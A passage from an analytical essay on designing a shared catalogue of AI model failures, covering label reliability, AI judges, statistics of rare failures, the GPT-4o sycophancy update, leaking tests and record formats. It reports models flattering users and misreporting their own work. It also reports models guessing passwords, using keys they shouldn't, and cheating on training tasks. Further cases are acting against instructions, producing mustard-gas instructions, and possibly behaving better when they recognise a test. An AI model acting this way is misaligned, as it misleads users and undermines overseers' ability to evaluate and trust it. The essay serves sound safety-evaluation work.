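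When 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, 68% of them gave different severity ratings from their first ones. Most users still considered CVSS useful. A list of model failures can also be useful with imperfect labels, but it should put its rule for each hard case in the entry, where people will see it, rather than in a separate manual.

### Psychiatry's pursuit of agreement

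Several taxonomies of AI failure, including *Psychopathia Machinalis*, follow the format of psychiatric manuals. Psychiatry is a good comparison because psychiatrists spent decades trying to make their labels reliable and then had to ask how useful the improvement was.

*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes the US–UK diagnostic project of about fifty years ago, in which American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. A comparison of illness rates between the two countries would therefore have partly measured differences in how psychiatrists diagnosed patients.

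In response, the third edition of the American manual, DSM-III, introduced explicit criteria in 1980. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, these criteria avoided hypothetical causes so that psychiatrists with different theories could use the same vocabulary. The argument for listing model failures by behavior is similar. The manual's task force also cared about validity, meaning whether a diagnosis corresponds to a real condition, but lacked the evidence to establish it and left it for later.

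Results from the fifth edition, DSM-5, were mixed. In its field trials, clinicians diagnosed the same patients on two occasions. Florian Seemüller, a psychiatrist writing in *DSM-5*, a collection of views on the manual, reports these kappas:

| Diagnosis | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.50 |
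| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 |

Seemüller considers even 0.40 good, but calls the result for major depression "very disappointing". These figures are not directly comparable with those for AI failures, because a patient may describe different symptoms at a second interview, while annotators of a transcript all read the same words. Running the model again and having another person label the new transcript would be closer to a second interview.

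The trials also covered only a small part of the manual. *Book Review*, a review of Vanheule's *Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited*, quotes him as pointing out that researchers could calculate kappa for only 20 of 347 categories. He concludes that the manual is no more reliable than it was 40 years ago. A list of model failures could easily have good average reliability based on its common entries and no evidence for the rest.

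The deeper objection is that people can agree on a label that doesn't pick out anything real. Suppose a list defined "verbal inflation" as three or more exclamation marks in a reply. Kappa would be close to 1, but the label might not predict whether the model flatters people or misjudges their work. *What kind of science for psychiatry?* describes a growing concern that DSM-III gained its reliability at the expense of validity, partly by adopting precise thresholds on limited evidence. According to the first page of a leading textbook, quoted in *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, there is "little reason to believe that these categories are valid". Tyrer (2018) takes a milder view in the subtitle of *Robert Spitzer's legacy*, an essay on the psychiatrist associated with DSM-III: "agreement is halfway to truth".

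Widespread use can hide the problem. Major funders often framed research in terms of DSM categories, so evidence accumulated about those categories and made them seem natural, while researchers had less chance to develop new ones. The same could happen if developers trained and tested their models against a fixed set of failure entries. Keeping the original transcripts would let researchers relabel them if someone found a better way to divide the failures.

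A list of behaviors avoids part of the objection. An entry for retreating under pushback describes something a reader can check in the transcript, without asserting that the model has a disorder. But treating the entry as a single problem with a single remedy is a stronger claim. In 1970 the psychiatrists Robins and Guze proposed testing diagnoses by whether they ran in families, followed a typical course, responded to the same treatment and showed up in laboratory tests. Rough equivalents for AI would be whether related models share the failure, whether one change to training reduces all forms of it, and whether researchers can find a common mechanism in the activations.

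### AI models as judges

Human labeling is slow. Barke and colleagues estimate that annotating their 170 runs took 62.5 hours, with most runs taking 20 minutes or more. An AI judge can label thousands of transcripts and apply the same written instructions to each. How closely its labels match human labels depends a great deal on what it is given. The judge for MAST reached a kappa of 0.58 when given only the definitions and 0.77 when Cemri and colleagues added examples.

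Fei and colleagues found that access to evidence matters too. A judge that read only the transcript of a research run scored 0.53 against human labels, while one that could also open the agent's code, data and logs scored 0.75. Some failures can't be seen in a transcript, such as a report that describes a method the agent never ran. The second judge also followed a stricter procedure, with rules drawn from earlier rounds of annotation, so the extra files may not explain the whole improvement.

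High agreement between two AI judges is harder to interpret. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT for failures that the user gave no sign of noticing. They defined eight patterns, including "the confidence trap", in which the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. They compared the labels of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 10,000 conversations:

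| What the judges read | Kappa over all patterns | Average kappa per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| A report of signals in the conversation | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The report pooled tags that three models, including both judges, had assigned to each turn, such as a tag for a frustrated user. Potts and Sudhof chose the report-only method because it produced the highest agreement. But both judges read the same report, so any mistake in it would affect both, and agreement fell when they could also see the conversation. The kappa of 0.81 shows that the two models interpret a summary alike, but the comparison included no human labels, so it does not show that people would label the conversations the same way. Potts and Sudhof's finding that 79% of failures were invisible should therefore be treated as one model's estimate.

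Two judges can share an error and still agree perfectly. Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts contain flattery, and both judges miss the same 10 because in those the model flattered by leaving out criticism. The judges agree on all 100 transcripts, so their kappa is 1, but they report a rate of 10% instead of 20%. Adding a third judge with the same blind spot would not help. Shared blind spots are plausible when the judges are models trained on similar text, though the studies here do not measure how often they occur.

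However, judges do not always agree. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes three models that were given the same answers, correct solutions and definitions, but disagreed about the detailed causes of failure. Such disagreement is useful because it can direct human reviewers to the doubtful cases.

Errors also matter more when they are all in the same direction. Luan and colleagues used AI judges to decide whether a repeated run had reproduced the original failure, then checked 72 of the verdicts by hand. They confirmed five errors, all of them matches that the judge had missed. A list that relied on such a judge to link new reports to existing entries would tend to create duplicates and undercount recurring failures. Reviewing only the cases that the judge accepts as matches would not reveal these errors, so people also need to check a random sample of the cases it rejects.

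## Does an entry stay valid when the model changes?

A model's version number isn't enough to tell whether the model flatters users, whereas an administrator can tell from a version number whether a server has the Heartbleed flaw. Even if all readers label transcripts the same way, they are measuring a rate, which depends on the prompt, settings, tools and instructions the model receives.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), its report on testing the model, has examples of all four. The model reliably refused plain requests for drug recipes but occasionally answered when the request used a molecular formula. It complied with harmful requests more often when testers turned off its extended thinking (reasoning written before it answers) or set its effort to "low". In trials where it operated a desktop computer, it once filled a spreadsheet with instructions for making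 mustard gas, and some kinds of misuse seen in these trials were rare or absent in text-only tests. When a task on the computer was impossible, it often improvised, for instance by writing and sending a missing email itself, even if its instructions discouraged this. Such instructions had worked on earlier Claude models, so a company that relied on them would have lost that protection by upgrading.

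### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model encourages a user's delusion in 0.1% of conversations, and a tester runs 300 of them. If p is the true rate and n is the number of independent trials,

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the tester will probably report a clean result. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, the same failure rate would mean 500,000 failures a week.

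By the same formula, if the true failure rate were 1%, 300 trials would produce no failures only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so being equally confident that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports about 52,000 prompts in which the model could act deceptively to advance a goal, half of them with extended thinking on. The model took deceptive actions twice, both times with thinking off. If thinking made no difference, there would still be a one-in-four chance of both cases occurring with it off, so the result is little evidence that thinking helps. The absence of deceptive actions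 with thinking on puts the rate in that mode below about 0.01%, but only for artificial scenarios like Anthropic's.

Comparing two versions takes even more trials. Suppose an update cuts a failure from 1% to 0.5%, and a tester runs each version 1,000 times. The expected counts are 10 and 5, but about 12% of the time the new version will fail at least as often as the old one.

Fixing a software flaw usually means removing the faulty code, but a developer who fixes a model's behavior can truthfully claim only that a named version failed in less than a stated share of trials on a named test. The developer may also have withdrawn the version, which protects its users but doesn't show whether the next version will fail in the same way. Or the developer may have added an instruction or a filter, which leaves the model's tendency in place. A list should record which of these happened, because the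 behavior could reappear in a product without those protections. For example, a customer who uses the model through an API may not get the developer's filter.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used all but one of these remedies in a single week. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter account, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

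The update passed most of its checks. The results of OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

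None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, and had discouraged sycophancy in its behavior specification. It weighed favorable numbers and a few testers' impressions and chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

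If the failure had been listed with a standing test, the doubtful testers would have had a measurement to cite alongside the trial's results. User approval is a poor check on a model that has learned to please users, and the flattery may have improved those results. The test would also have applied to the finished update, where the problem arose, as well as to each separate change. Sharma and colleagues had published suitable sycophancy tests in 2023, and Anthropic ran them on Claude Opus 4 the month after the update.

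Still, those tests check whether a model shifts its answers and feedback to suit the user. OpenAI's update also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, so a model could have done reasonably well on the tests and still caused much of the harm. In the draft entry tree for sycophancy, the entry for unwarranted emotional validation covers the anger, but no entry clearly covers the impulsive actions. A shared list could have given OpenAI a better test, but OpenAI could still have overruled the result. Its later promise to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements are imperfect, was at least as important as the sycophancy tests it added.

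OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes gave too little detail. If the notes had included the old and new rates for a few listed failures, users would also have known what to look for.

### Do failures survive into the next model?

If every new model failed in entirely new ways, a list would be out of date within months. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) roughly measures how much carries over between models. It places prompts on a grid by how indirect the request is and how much authority the user claims, then compares which cells a search filled for each model. The measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of cells filled for both models divided by the number filled for at least one. If each model has 90 filled cells and they share 60, the similarity is 60 ÷ 120, or 0.50.

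That was the figure for Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, although Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes the newer model as substantially more aligned than its predecessor. Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similarity of 0.55. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies, had the highest similarity, at 0.69. Haiku 3.5 also overlapped slightly more with Llama 4 Maverick (0.55) than with its own successor. These figures suggest that many weak spots are common across models rather than inherited within a family. But the search covered less than 30% of the grid for these models, so part of the overlap may be due to which areas were searched.

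Applying the same judge to several generations of models gives better evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often models misdescribed their own work during training, using only tasks that all the models shared. The rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. One entry could have covered the whole series, and its record would show that the failure became rarer but did not disappear.

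The same card describes a failure that did not become rarer. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, which rewarded guessing. When Anthropic built a test for this, every released Claude model it tested guessed passwords in every run. The behavior existed before the test did, so a failure may enter a list long after models begin to show it.

### One name, several tests

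Anthropic has kept the name "sycophancy" across successive system cards but replaced the tests for it. The card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) repeats the experiments by Sharma and colleagues. The Sonnet 4.5 card (September 2025) uses new sets of prompts. The Opus 4.5 card (November 2025) relies mainly on an automated audit, in which one AI model probes another in simulated situations and a third scores the transcripts. The Opus 4.6 card (February 2026) uses a revised version of that audit.

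| Model | Main tests for sycophancy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Questions on which the user hints at an answer; feedback on work the user did or didn't write | Similar to earlier models, with warmer feedback on the user's own work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five sets of single prompts, on subjects such as terrible business ideas and delusions; audit scores | Much lower than earlier models |
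| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 1,800 audit investigations, scored by Sonnet 4.5; 260 turns from real conversations | A new low in the audit, but worse than Haiku 4.5 on the real conversations |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2,400 audit investigations, scored by a version of Opus 4.5 | No meaningful change from Opus 4.5 |

The definition of sycophancy also changed. The 2025 experiments on Opus 4 measured, in the draft tree's terms, adopting a stated position and inflated assessment. The audits of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 defined sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". A model that quietly accepted a user's wrong answer to a chemistry question might do badly in the 2025 experiments but well in the audits.

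Comparisons are sound only within a card, because there Anthropic reruns the older models with the same auditor, scorer and instructions. If Opus 4.5 beat its predecessors in one card and Opus 4.6 matched Opus 4.5 in a later one, it follows that Opus 4.6 beats those predecessors only if both cards' tests would rank the models in the same order. Even within the November card, two tests rank models differently. One used 260 real turns from conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. Anthropic thinks Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.5 on these turns because Haiku's training emphasized pushing back, occasionally to the point of harshness, and Opus 4.5 had further training to soften this.

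A score can also improve while a new problem appears. When a simulated user claimed that 10% of Americans lacked vitamin D, Sonnet 4.5 replied that the figure was 25–40%, but when the user claimed 70%, it replied 5–25%. The model no longer agreed with the user, but its answer still depended on the user's claim. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 and slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A list that tracked only flattery would record the improvement and miss the increase in wet blanket responses.

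Anthropic revises its criteria to keep up with new risks and better auditors, which is sensible for a developer searching for unknown problems. But measuring a trend requires part of the test to stay the same.

### Tests that leak or wear out

A test that stays the same may end up in the training data. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic noticed that an early version sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from one of Anthropic's published experiments. The model's training data had included about 150,000 transcripts from that experiment, without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Further training mostly removed these references, but Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rely on tests related to the experiment for this model. It now adds canary strings to transcripts it publishes, so that developers who look for these distinctive markers can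 find the material and exclude it from training.

If a shared list publishes exact prompts, such as those LVE recorded, anyone can repeat a test, but a future model could also learn the expected answers. A maintainer could publish the method and some sample prompts and leave the remaining prompts with a trusted tester, though the list would then be less open.

Tests also stop being informative when newer models no longer show the behavior the tests depend on. Researchers checked whether a model's written reasoning was honest by planting clues to the answer and seeing whether the model admitted using them. Opus 4 used the clues much less than earlier models did, which left fewer cases to examine. By Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic no longer considered the results of its best tests of this kind meaningful. Old scores from these tests should stay on record, but they aren't proof that the reasoning became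 honest.

An old test can stop detecting a failure that a newer model still has, as the Mythos 5.1 card shows. Anthropic looked for cases in which models searched for or used passwords and keys they shouldn't have. It found none for Mythos 5.1 on a fixed set of training tasks that dated back to the earliest model in the comparison. Across all of the model's training tasks, including some newer ones, the rate was 0.43%. Earlier models had never attempted those newer tasks, so the higher rate doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 was worse than they were.

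A changed score may not mean that the behavior changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports a score of 0.868 for avoiding hateful content and explains in a note that OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Anyone comparing versions without the transcripts would have recorded a regression.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave better because it recognizes the test. In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. In early 2026 the institute found that Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3% of interactions. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. It was better at recognizing tests but mentioned them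 less, so discarding the transcripts that mention testing would not solve the problem. The rate of such comments also depends on the test used, and Sonnet 4.5's rate was 11.4% in the later study rather than 16.6%.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior much. Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns in Sonnet 4.5 associated with seeing a situation as artificial. This could make the model misbehave more often, particularly by cooperating with misuse, but even in the worst case it behaved no worse than Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4. So some of the improvement over those models was probably real.

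Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports a similarly mixed result. GPT-5 showed awareness of alignment testing in 14% of samples, and those samples contained less covert misbehavior overall. This correlation came from differences between scenarios, and there was no consistent link within individual scenarios. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaves better when tested, but no longer considered the overall correlation clear evidence that it does. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model showed so much awareness in preliminary testing. The trend in awareness can also be unclear. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that two measures of awareness moved in opposite directions.

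Tests based on real conversations are harder for a model to recognize as tests, and measuring live traffic avoids the problem almost entirely. But only developers have the traffic, and they may measure it differently. Outside testers can at least report how often a model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether its behavior differed in those transcripts.

### A record in three parts

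These problems are easier to manage if a list separates entries, tests and observations. Each entry describes a failure without model names or failure rates, so it doesn't go out of date when a model does. Each test has its own identifier and version number. Each observation is a dated result that links one test version to one exact model version.

A product name isn't exact enough to identify the model that was observed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year without changing the name, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5 Instant, from August 15 and October 3, 2025. Conversely, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters and differ only in name and safeguards. An observation therefore needs to include the version or date, the mode, the instructions and the safeguards. Longpre and colleagues add that developers want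 to know the user's location, since local law can affect what a product does.

OpenAI has published enough to fill in most of a record for GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes as its successor. The scores below are from a passage of that card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, and the identifiers are invented:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Entry F-12 | Deference to the user (also called sycophancy): the model's judgment moves toward what would please the user, without evidence that justifies the move |
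| Test F-12-A, version 1 | A fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw a bad response; a lower score is better |
| Observation 1 | GPT-4o, most recent version as of August 2025: 0.145 |
| Observation 2 | gpt-5-main, August 2025: 0.052 |
| Also needed for both | Version identifier, system prompt, settings, number of messages, grader and margin of error |

The scores go under the broad entry because OpenAI gives one figure for sycophancy as a whole. A figure for inflated praise alone would go under the narrower entry. The score fell by 64% from one model to the other. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Those results need a separate test identifier, F-12-B, because a test on live conversations measures something different from a test on chosen messages. They also need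 a starting rate, since a 69% fall could be a drop from 10% to about 3% or from 1% to about 0.3%.

Any change to the messages, the grader or its instructions should produce a new test version. Before dropping the old version, testers should run both versions on at least one older model while the developer still offers it. Observations should also include how many trials failed and how badly. Anthropic points out that its average scores can't distinguish a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time from one that always helps ruin a friend's birthday party.

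### Retiring, splitting and redirecting

A maintainer shouldn't retire an entry just because current models pass its test, since the failure can return. GPT-4o's sycophancy grew after a change in training rewards. If the identifier for sycophancy had been retired before then, the new reports would not have been linked to the old ones. It would be better to mark the entry "not seen recently" and give the date and detection limit of the latest test. Tests can be retired more freely. If one leaks or becomes too easy, the maintainer should stop accepting new results from it, keep the old results and explain why it was closed.

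Maintainers need to retire an entry when its definition turns out to be unusable or describes no distinct failure. They should never reuse its number, and anyone who looks it up should find an explanation. When two entries prove to be duplicates, one number should redirect to the other. When an entry is too broad, it should keep its number as the parent of narrower entries with new numbers. Old observations should stay with the parent unless someone can relabel them from the transcripts, because guessing would create false trends in the narrower entries.

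Some failures become possible only when a model gains a new ability. A chatbot that can't use a computer can't guess a password at a login screen, and recording its failure rate as zero would make it look better behaved than an agent. Anthropic's audit handles such cases reasonably well by giving no score when a measure doesn't apply. A list should likewise distinguish "unable" from "not seen in 3,000 trials" and "not tested".

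Sometimes a model has the tools a failure requires but lacks the skill. Anthropic had older models attempt its computer-use training tasks to check for ways to cheat, but those models couldn't find some of the cheats that Mythos 5.1 later found. When Anthropic reviewed the tasks again, it flagged about half of them as rewarding cheating or making it possible. A weaker model's low failure rate may therefore be a poor guide to the next model's, and testers should repeat old tests when a model gains a relevant ability.

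A new ability doesn't always require a new entry. Dangerous instructions in a spreadsheet are the same failure as dangerous instructions in a chat, so they belong under the existing entry, with the tool noted in the observation. Guessing passwords is a different behavior, which a tester can recognize without knowing how the model answers in conversation. It would need its own number, and earlier models without computer access would be listed under it as "unable".
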